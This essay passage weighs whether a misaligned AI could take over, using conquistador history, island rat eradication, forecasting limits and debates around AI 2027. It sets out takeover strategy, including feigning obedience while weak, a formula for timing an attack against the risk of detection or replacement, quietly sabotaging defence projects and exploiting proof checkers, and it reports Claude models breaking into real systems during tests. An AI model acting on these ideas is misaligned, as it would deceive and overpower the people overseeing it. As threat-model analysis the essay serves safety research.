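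Wars won by the weaker side would be a less useful precedent if the AI wanted to rule. In Arreguín-Toft's theory, the weak side defends and can win by lasting until the attacker withdraws. Rebels who had to take over a whole country did worse, winning 11 per cent of the guerrilla wars in Balcells and Kalyvas's data. A closer precedent would be a small force that set out to conquer a much larger society and succeeded.

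### Three conquests

Kokotajlo describes three such cases in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

| Commander | His own force | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Took the capital in 1521, two years after landing |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 men | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Captured the emperor in 1532; Spanish control was complete by 1572 |
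| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men | Ports and empires around the Indian Ocean | Held the strategic ports he wanted by 1513 |

Cortés fought some of the peoples he met on his way inland and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received him in Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. In 1520 a revolt drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, where people were already thinking of rebelling, and returned the next year with a huge allied army.

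Pizarro invited the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, to a meeting and ambushed him. Atahualpa had brought 6,000 unarmed men, and about 2,000 of them died, according to Fourie's *How did 168 Spanish Conquistadores Capture an Empire?* Pizarro then gave orders through his prisoner for months before killing him.

Kokotajlo thinks technology only partly explains these conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. The invaders also had experience. The Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa, the Spanish had conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Incas had no such experience of Europeans, and they apparently did not expect Pizarro to kidnap their emperor, although Cortés had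 kidnapped the Aztec emperor thirteen years earlier.

Experience counts as a cognitive advantage, since it helped the invaders choose better actions. But it came from practice, and Kokotajlo considers it implausible that one small region produced so many exceptional commanders at once. An AI would have no practice at taking over the world. He suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this. That is possible, but the conquests can't show it. Unlike Atahualpa, an AI could have read about Cortés and Pizarro, but many of the people it would be trying to fool have read about them too.

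### Disease, steel and allies

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett objected that European diseases were the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) reports that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people in Mexico in 1519–20. Kokotajlo answered that even after losing 90 per cent of its strength, the Spaniards' opponent would have been about 1,000 times their size instead of 10,000. Barnett replied that a society that has lost 90 per cent of its people can hardly organise a defence.

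Barnett has a point about organisation, but most of the deaths in Mexico came long after the Aztec empire had fallen. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* gives an estimate of 25 million people before the conquest, of whom a fifth to a third died of smallpox within six months. Epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million. Smallpox arrived too late to explain how Cortés took the emperor hostage, but it probably helped him in the final siege, because it killed the new Aztec ruler, Cuitláhuac, and many of his warriors.

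In Peru, an epidemic had killed the previous emperor and helped start a civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, so his case is Kokotajlo's best answer to Barnett. But Afonso wanted only ports, which he could seize and hold by force, and he had better ships and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro.

Steel mattered less than one might think. Many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. The Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. They were nearly wiped out several times.

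Cortés's local allies did most of the fighting. At the final assault on Tenochtitlan, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The defenders numbered between 80,000 and 300,000, so the two armies may well have been about the same size. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall rejects the idea that a few Spaniards quickly brought down great empires.

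Kokotajlo accepts much of this and builds his argument on it. He calls conquest a diplomatic process in which the conqueror persuades people to obey, partly by looking like the ruler everyone else is about to obey. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to be stronger than all his opponents combined. This seems to explain what happened better than superior weapons or germs alone. It doesn't settle how much credit Cortés deserves, because the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs and were using him as much as he was using them.

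One battle in Cortés's campaign nearly isolates the effect of generalship. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés with a force twice the size of his. Cortés left 200 men to guard the emperor, surprised Narváez with the rest, and recruited the survivors. Both sides were Spanish, so neither had an advantage in steel, horses or immunity to disease. Better choices seem to have overcome odds of a little over three to one, which is impressive but far short of a thousand to one.

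### What an AI could copy

Of the conquistadors' methods, diplomacy is probably the easiest for an AI to copy. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, after which the advisers gradually become the real rulers. The advisers would need people with rivals to defeat, but no army of their own. Unlike the Tlaxcalans, who had no way of knowing what Spain would do in Mexico afterwards, people today have long discussed the danger of such an alliance. But a government losing a war might accept the risk anyway.

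The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution mainly by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful states. An AI could do this too, by staying obedient and useful while it was weak.

The Spaniards' advantage from disease would be harder for an AI to copy. An AI would be immune to human diseases, and Barnett suggests studying engineered pandemics as a separate risk. But the Spaniards brought their epidemic by accident, while an AI would have to make one, which takes a laboratory and people to work in it. If the AI still depended on human technicians to keep its computers running, the epidemic would also kill people it needed. Kokotajlo suggests that software might be enough to provide new weapons, such as better piloting for military drones or better analysis of intelligence. The AI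 then wouldn't have to build factories, though it would still need control of somebody's drones.

An AI would also lack the conquistadors' safe home base. The Aztecs could destroy Cortés's army but could not reach Spain, which could send more ships. A new AI would run in data centres that its opponents owned.

### The expeditions that failed

Famous conquests are a selected sample, since people remember the expeditions that succeeded. Kokotajlo denies picking his cases to fit his argument. He says that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so the Spanish had no other comparable empires to fail against. Before searching, he also predicted from Cortés and Pizarro alone that he would find a third conqueror from the same region and period, and he found Afonso after about 20 minutes. But he was looking for a success, and a search for failures would have found some too.

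Asked about failures after his talk, Kokotajlo estimated that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same, and the Peruvian conquest was Pizarro's third expedition. Hernando de Soto, the captain Pizarro sent ahead to meet Atahualpa, later led his own expedition through North America with steel, horses and first-hand experience of conquering an empire. He found no empire to conquer and died there in 1542.

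Europeans also lost to states they had known for centuries. The Asian Review of Books' review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* calls North Africa a "black hole" for the Portuguese and the Habsburgs, who committed huge numbers of men and sums of money there. In 1698 the Omanis took Mombasa from the Portuguese despite its European-style fortifications.

The failures matter because a reader who knew only the successful commanders would conclude that skill made victory nearly certain. Suppose a conquest takes ten dangerous steps, such as entering the capital or escaping from it, and a skilled commander survives each with a probability of 0.8. The chance of surviving all ten is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent. The successes still show that a small force can win, which is all Kokotajlo claims. If ten AI systems each made an independent attempt with an 11 per cent chance of success, the probability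 that at least one succeeded would be about 68 per cent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because the first failure would make people more alert to later ones.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Comparing humans with chimpanzees avoids relying on a few lucky expeditions. AISafety.info argues that humans have power over chimpanzees because we are smarter, and that we would defeat them even if they were as numerous as we are. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, laughed when BBC Science Focus asked him about a war with AI, and asked whether chimpanzees could win a war against humans.

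Chimpanzees couldn't win a conflict with humans today, when humans have rifles, vehicles and radios. But a thousand people without tools might do badly against a thousand chimpanzees, which are physically stronger. For most of our species' history, people were thinly scattered and could not have threatened chimpanzees as a whole. Later humans had much the same brains but became able to threaten them because each generation added to what earlier ones had learned. Intelligence made this possible, but it took an extremely long time, and the chimpanzees never understood what was happening.

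An AI could skip much of that delay, since it would start with most of what humans have written down. But its opponents would own the mines and factories, and they could recognise a threat and explain it to one another. The comparison supports the view that a large cognitive advantage becomes decisive if nobody stops it from being turned into material power, but it is much weaker evidence about a conflict that starts before that has happened.

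Humans have also wiped out many other large animals, usually without intending to, such as the moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand. Large animals breed slowly, so hunters can wipe them out by killing slightly more each year than are born. People have accidentally exterminated other species by carrying invasive animals, such as rats, on their ships. Invasive species are the main cause of extinctions on islands, which account for 61 per cent of known extinctions since the 1500s, according to *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022). An AI might likewise destroy humanity as a side effect of something else, without fighting a war.

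Deliberate extermination has proved much harder. Smallpox and rinderpest, a cattle disease that the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) declared gone in 2011, are the only infectious diseases humans have eradicated. Our World in Data's *Eradication of Diseases* describes polio and Guinea worm as getting closer. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports a record low of 10 human cases in 2025. Humans have still not eradicated the worm, even though it cannot plan and the cognitive gap could hardly be wider. They have had less success against mosquitoes. Dengue, which mosquitoes spread, reached a record 15.1 million infections in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *WHO Assessment Finds NTD Intervention Needs Fell 36% Since 2010* (2026).

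### Clearing islands of rats

Rats and mice thrive on every inhabited continent, but humans have often eradicated them from islands. Spatz and colleagues reviewed 1,550 attempts to remove invasive vertebrates from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Of the 1,227 attempts that remained after excluding unfinished ones and islands that the animals later recolonised, 1,081 (88 per cent) succeeded. The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because people tend not to report failures.

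| Target | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate | Animals later returned | Median size of cleared island |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 545 | 74 | 88% | 135 | 10 hectares |
| Mice | 51 | 19 | 73% | 7 | 60 hectares |
| Cats | 80 | 12 | 87% | 5 | 260 hectares |
| Goats, deer and other hoofed animals | 150 | 13 | 92% | 4 | 510 hectares |

Half of the islands cleared of rats were no larger than about 14 football pitches. If the 135 recolonised islands count as failures, the success rate against rats falls from 88 to 72 per cent. Goats rarely came back, and hunters cleared them from much larger islands.

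*Factors leading to successful island rodent eradications following initial failure* (Samaniego, Kappes and colleagues, 2021) sets out the three conditions for eradicating rodents from an island. The method must put every animal at risk, it must remove animals faster than they breed even when few are left, and no new animals may arrive. The first condition is extremely hard to meet. If poison kills 99.9 per cent of 10,000 rats and the 10 survivors double in number every three months, there will be 10,000 again in two and a half years. The campaign would have to cut each rat's chance of survival to about 1 in 95,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of killing them all.

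*Factors associated with rodent eradication failure* (Holmes, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) analysed 216 attempts to eradicate rats from islands, 31 of which failed. Failure was more common on islands that were hot, larger than 35 square kilometres or farmed. Land crabs also made failure more likely, probably because they eat the bait. Dropping poison from the air worked better than spreading it on the ground. Campaigns that used bait stations failed more often when they used measurements of the remaining rats to decide when to stop, which suggests that the last few were hard to detect.

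People also got better with practice. On 17 islands where a first attempt failed, later attempts succeeded on 14, and Samaniego and colleagues found mistakes, such as gaps in the baiting, behind every failure. Mice once seemed especially difficult, yet every recorded attempt against them in the 14 years before the 2021 study succeeded. People improved because they had learned which methods worked, not because the rats and mice had become less intelligent. They could learn this way because rats don't retaliate after a failed attempt, whereas an AI that tried to destroy humanity and failed might not get a second try.

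Unlike rats, humans breed slowly, so survivors would take centuries to replace heavy losses, and no reinforcements could arrive from outside Earth. Only the first of the three conditions, the attacker's need to reach everyone, would protect them. Killing 99.9 per cent of eight billion people would still leave eight million, spread over every continent and able to work out what was killing them. But an AI would not need to reach everyone to take control, just as humans control cities that are full of rats.

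Rats also survive in those cities partly because there are limits to what people are willing to do to kill them. Nobody is prepared to poison a whole continent, because the poison would kill other animals and endanger people. On inhabited islands, where such concerns matter most, the success rate in the global review was 82 per cent, though Holmes and colleagues found no clear effect of human habitation. An AI that didn't care about people or wildlife would have fewer reasons to hold back, but it would still have to avoid wrecking the power stations and data centres it ran on, many of which are in or near places where people live.

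## What widens or narrows an AI's advantage outside games

A chess engine can look many moves ahead because the rules define every possible move. In a conflict outside games, an AI would have to predict weather, machines, markets and people. Some of these systems are *chaotic*, meaning that a small error in measuring their current state grows exponentially into a large error in the forecast.

Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, derive the usual estimate of how far ahead anyone can forecast such a system. If errors grow at a rate $\lambda$, an initial error $\delta_0$ becomes about $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$ after a time $t$. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches $\Delta$, the largest the forecaster can tolerate, so the horizon is

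$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Measuring the present a million times more precisely extends a forecast by only $13.8/\lambda$, because the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. Errors double about 20 times in that period. If they double every day, the forecaster gains 20 days, and another million-fold improvement adds only 20 more.

*An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* explains that large errors in real systems usually grow more slowly than tiny ones, so the horizon can be longer than the formula suggests. But the faster growth of tiny errors also makes extra precision less useful. If errors double every hour while they are tiny and every five days once they are large, making an already tiny error a million times smaller extends the horizon by only 20 hours.

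Meteorologists have long thought that this kind of error growth limits detailed weather forecasts to about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. They adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. In 61 forecasts that they adjusted over a longer period, some skill lasted for 33 days. But they needed to know the later weather to find these starting conditions, so no forecaster could have done the same at the time. Part of the gain came from cancelling GraphCast's mistakes, since the same starting conditions reduced the error of a second AI model by at most 21 per cent.

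AI weather models may forecast well partly because they ignore detail. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models lack the butterfly effect, the very rapid growth of tiny errors, because their training data leave out small, fast processes. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, networks trained only on the large, slow variables made errors about a seventh as large as those of networks trained on all the variables. Today's AI models learned from about 40 years of records, although an old estimate that Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite put the amount needed to learn to forecast the weather from past data at about $10^{30}$ years.

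Some limits remain however intelligent an AI is, but experts have been badly wrong about what they are. A planner may not need detailed predictions. Drivers can't foresee every gust of wind, but they correct the steering as they go, and an AI that reacted quickly could adjust its plan in the same way. When neither side can predict events or adjust to them, luck affects the outcome more, which helps the weaker side, as it does in poker.

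### AI forecasters against the best humans

Nobody has measured $\lambda$ for politics or war. The closest evidence comes from contests in which people and AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events, such as election results. *Superforecasters* are people with exceptional records in such contests.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the humans won.

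| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last difference is far too small to show that the humans were really better. But the four best individual forecasters of the summer were all human, and humans took six of the top ten places.

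*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, described an AI system that performed as well as superforecasters on another test, ForecastBench. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, found several systems that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute, which runs the test, warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

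Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown, so AI systems may be doing little more than copying the market. It also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI only matched the market. *The copier line* reports that of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the market price they were shown and none demonstrably beat it. These results are a good reason to doubt that AI has an independent edge on market questions. They matter less for the questions that the institute generates from economic and other data, where 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

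AI systems have quickly caught up with the best human forecasters, but they have nothing like the lead that chess engines have over humans. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance decides so much that humans are already close to the limit. They expect the same of persuading people to act against their own interests. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that a limit must exist, but that there is no reason for it to lie at the human level. Around 1980, the best known forecasters were professional pundits. Superforecasters then beat the pundits, and teams of superforecasters with simple tools did better still.

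The results so far fit both views, since a system would be level with humans now whether it was about to overtake them or had reached the limit. A few more seasons should help show which is right.

An AI whose forecasts are no more accurate than a human's could still have a large advantage if it makes them much faster. De Neufville (2026) estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the estimate is plausible. For a 40-hour week, it implies a speed-up of about 80 times. A general who can get only one careful forecast a week has to make most decisions by guessing. An AI could compare the likely results of dozens of plans in that time. However, forecasting contests mostly cover events that the forecaster can't influence, whereas in a conflict the other side reacts to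 what the forecaster does.

### Does strategy reward intelligence less?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that long-term planning is unlikely to give an AI much advantage, because prediction has limits. The longer a plan runs, the more its result depends on chance and other people's decisions. At some point even a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone with a few rules of thumb. Barak and Edelman conclude that extra intelligence helps less as the planning horizon grows.

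They distinguish work that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from strategies that nobody can judge until years later. They expect AI to be far better than people at the first kind and perhaps only slightly better at the second. The contest that matters would then be between an AI with long-term goals and humans who use AI tools for short-term work. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and doubt the first would have much advantage.

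Barak and Edelman cite the test scores of Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance examination. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and members of parliament about 0.7. If quick information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about 3 standard deviations above average.

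These scores, like the records of past wars, cover only the human range, so they can't show what a mind far beyond that range could do. Companies and voters also choose leaders for their connections, confidence and trustworthiness, so the scores partly reflect how people get these jobs rather than how much intelligence would help someone do them.

One reader of the essay objected that Barak and Edelman's argument holds only if every long-range strategy fails, since an AI needs just one that beats humans. Another pointed out that science has long-term programmes too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

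AI has since solved important open problems in mathematics, which de Neufville gives as a reason for taking AI forecasters more seriously. But others can check a proof on its merits even if it runs to hundreds of pages, so this success fits Barak and Edelman's distinction. Their argument has a larger problem, which is that an AI might not need a clever ten-year plan. They accept that AI could become far better than people at hacking and technological research, and a series of short-term successes in those fields might be enough. They reply that humans would have the same tools, but this holds only if those tools continue to serve humans.

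### Speed and copies

Outside games, nobody has to take turns as chess players do. An AI that could plan, act and see the result in an hour would get 24 attempts for each response from a human committee that acted once a day. It could also exploit an opportunity before people noticed it, and it would not get tired.

Thinking faster doesn't make ships, factories or chemical reactions faster, however. If a plan takes a time $A$ to think through and a time $B$ to carry out, thinking $s$ times faster reduces the total to

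$$\frac{A}{s} + B$$

Suppose a new weapon takes 60 days to design and 40 days to build. Thinking a thousand times faster cuts the total from 100 days to just over 40, but even faster thinking cannot bring it below 40. Faster thinking therefore helps most in conflicts that consist mainly of thinking and communicating, such as breaking into computers or manipulating a market.

Copying an AI adds to its numbers and lets all the copies benefit from one copy's training. But because the copies are similar, a trick like the ring attack on KataGo would probably work against all of them, whereas the people in a human army make different mistakes.

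A larger team isn't necessarily better, because extra members don't by themselves make up for poor judgement. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of the best ten. The bots varied widely in quality, so this is only weak evidence about how a team of identical copies would perform.

### Why major wars might stay indecisive

The political scientist Weisiger (2025) doubts that better and faster thinking would make wars between major powers decisive. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he considers a country with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, fighting one without it.

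His first argument is that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If Allied generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have surrounded the German army. An AGI might choose the best available gamble and still lose.

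Modern firepower also inflicts heavy losses on any army that gathers its forces for a breakthrough. Defenders spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time. An AGI could find the route through their positions with the fewest losses, but even those might be very heavy.

Weisiger thinks speed would help more, for example in coordinating swarms of drones. But armies can respond quickly to new weapons, as both sides in Ukraine have done by countering drones with electronic jamming and simple nets. War also destroys so much equipment that an army with an AGI would need constant replacements, and its factories would limit how fast it could fight. Nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on a country's most important interests, since a single successful strike could cause intolerable losses. And a conqueror would still have to govern people who didn't want to obey, as the United States found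 in Afghanistan and Iraq.

These are good reasons to doubt that the first country with an AGI could quickly defeat another major power, but they apply less well to a conflict between an AI and humans. The difficulty of governing matters only to an AI that needs people to change their behaviour. Nuclear deterrence works against governments with cities to lose. An AI with copies on several continents might have less to fear, though it would still lose power lines and data centres. Weisiger also assumes a battle between prepared armies, which an AI might try to avoid by acting before anyone knew there was a conflict.

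### Choosing the moment

An AI that can hide its aims can stay obedient until its odds of winning improve. But waiting is risky if its owners might discover its plans, replace it with a newer system or build a rival AI.

Let $p_t$ be its chance of winning if it acts in year $t$, and let $h$ be the chance that one of these events ruins its plans before the next year. It gains by waiting another year if

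$$(1-h)\,p_{t+1} > p_t$$

Suppose the AI's chance of winning starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 a year to a maximum of 0.9. With a 10 per cent yearly risk, it should wait the full seven years, which gives it an overall chance of success of $0.9^7 \times 0.9$, or about 43 per cent. With a 30 per cent yearly risk, it should wait only one year, when its chance of winning is 0.3, which gives it an overall chance of 21 per cent.

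In this example, better detection raises the chance that the AI attacks from 48 to 70 per cent. But the AI is much weaker when it attacks, so humans do better overall. Frequent replacement has a similar effect, since a system that expects its owners to retire it next year can't wait seven years to attack. Replacement would put much less pressure on the AI to act early if it expected its successor to share its goals, or could influence the successor's training.

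Concealment could also continue after an attack began. *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise by the American research organisation RAND in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second round, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response. The organisers chose the one-week delay, so the exercise can't show how long identification would really take. But a government that blamed another country during such a delay might attack the wrong opponent.

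### Power, chips and labour

An AI needs electricity and computer chips, and people currently make and maintain the equipment that supplies both. Without electricity, it would stop as soon as its backup power ran out. Losing the chip factories would hurt it more slowly. If 5 per cent of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would still have about 60 per cent after ten years. An AI that brought down the world economy might therefore keep running for some time, but only if people or machines kept its power stations supplied and repaired.

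Intelligence doesn't remove these needs. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superintelligence would have to get energy from the same sources as everyone else, and that it could not design a working fusion power plant by thought alone. Like human engineers, it would have to run imperfect simulations, do experiments and improve the design, though it might need fewer attempts. The essay also argues that no superintelligence could overcome a missing queen in chess. The break-even handicap has risen since then, which is a reason to be careful about setting such limits too low, but the need for energy follows from the laws of physics and will not shift in the same way.

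Robots that could mine, build and repair things, including other robots, would end an AI's dependence on human technicians and remove one of its main reasons for restraint. An AI that understood this would have a strong reason to wait for them before starting a conflict. People might build such robots despite this risk because they would be extremely useful.

Hacking is a faster way for an AI to gain physical power, because it could take over machines that already exist. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that the models had been told were simulations. Weisiger argues that even an AGI would have no reliable way into systems that are physically disconnected from the internet, and that Russian cyberattacks have not disabled Ukrainian society. Disconnected systems can still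 be compromised through the files and equipment people carry in and out. Hacking can shut down a power station more easily than it can keep one running for years, so cyberattacks alone would be more useful to an AI that wanted to cause damage than to one that wanted to replace its human workers.

RAND has studied what AI and people could do to each other. In Scientific American, RAND's Michael Vermeer describes a 2025 analysis of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. The team found that this would be very hard but not impossible. They did not examine whether an AI would try.

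A second study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), considers three ways to stop an AI that has spread around the world. Governments could explode a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, shut down the global internet, or release a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. None is sure to work, and all could do serious harm. The first two would damage power supplies and communications that people also rely on, and an AI could count on people being reluctant to use them.

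### Whose side the defenders' AI is on

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that humans facing a hostile AI would have better defences than today's. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI gains the trust of its makers and the US government, then kills humanity with biological weapons. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, quotes and answers Buterin's main points in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025).

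Buterin accepts the scenario's very fast technological progress for the sake of argument, but argues that it would strengthen defence too. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps by then. People might wear devices that detect an infection and make a treatment on the spot. He would also give individuals loyal AI systems that run on their own computers. He would rather make everyone harder to attack than rely on one dominant power to find every attacker, because a hostile AI could take over that power's tools.

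The AI researcher Abram Demski replied that AI would produce all these defences, and that in the scenario the best AI systems are allied with one another. Those systems could fail to produce the defences that mattered, or produce poor versions. Kokotajlo thinks they could do this without attracting suspicion. A company might fund many impressive safety projects but neglect the few that would stop a takeover, and outsiders would disagree about whether the neglect was sinister.

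Tom Davidson, who also studies AI takeover, suggested that the company's employees test their AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defences and separately asking human experts for 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI to stop. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what was missing. Lukas Finnveden then pointed out that pressure from all of a company's staff would be much harder for an AI to resist than pressure from a few outsiders. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different from the situation he had imagined, in which the leaders trusted the AI and a handful of employees were worried.

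They also disagreed about how far behind the defenders could be and still prevent a takeover. Kokotajlo fears that a trustworthy AI could not overcome a six-month lead. Davidson thinks six months would matter little, because both defences and a takeover would require physical infrastructure that takes years to build. How much the lead matters depends largely on the form of the attack. If the attack needed two years of construction, defenders six months behind would have the same technology a year and a half before it was ready, but they would not catch up in time if it needed only three weeks of hacking.

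Even if there were several AI systems, none would necessarily defend humans. Finnveden expects several hostile superintelligences to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter answered that one of them might do better by siding with humans, who could offer it 80 per cent of future resources instead of a third. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither verify nor enforce such a deal with a superintelligence.

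Barak and Edelman offer a way to use AI tools without trusting them. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, so an AI could write software together with a mathematical proof that it is secure, and a simple program could check the proof. Ruthenis objects that a superintelligence might exploit errors in the checking program or mislead people about what the proof shows. That is a real danger, but a small checker that many people have examined gives an AI far less to exploit than a large system that people have to trust without checking. A proof would protect only against the attacks it covers, so it would not stop an AI from bribing the person who runs the software.

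The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about defence in general. A good password stops ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency, which can recruit insiders. Intelligence agencies therefore put great effort into checking that their own staff are not working for the enemy. The group thinks monitoring and other controls can work while AI is close to human level and can buy time, but would not contain a much more capable system indefinitely.

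*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more optimistic RAND paper, which holds that engineers can design practical safeguards to protect American infrastructure from a future superintelligence. Such safeguards would also protect against hostile states, criminals and companies that used AI to seize power. Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines would leave more room to build these defences. He also suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the quick defeat in *AI 2027*. But if the first superintelligence had already won its makers' trust, he would still expect it to have both more skill and a stronger position than its human opponents.
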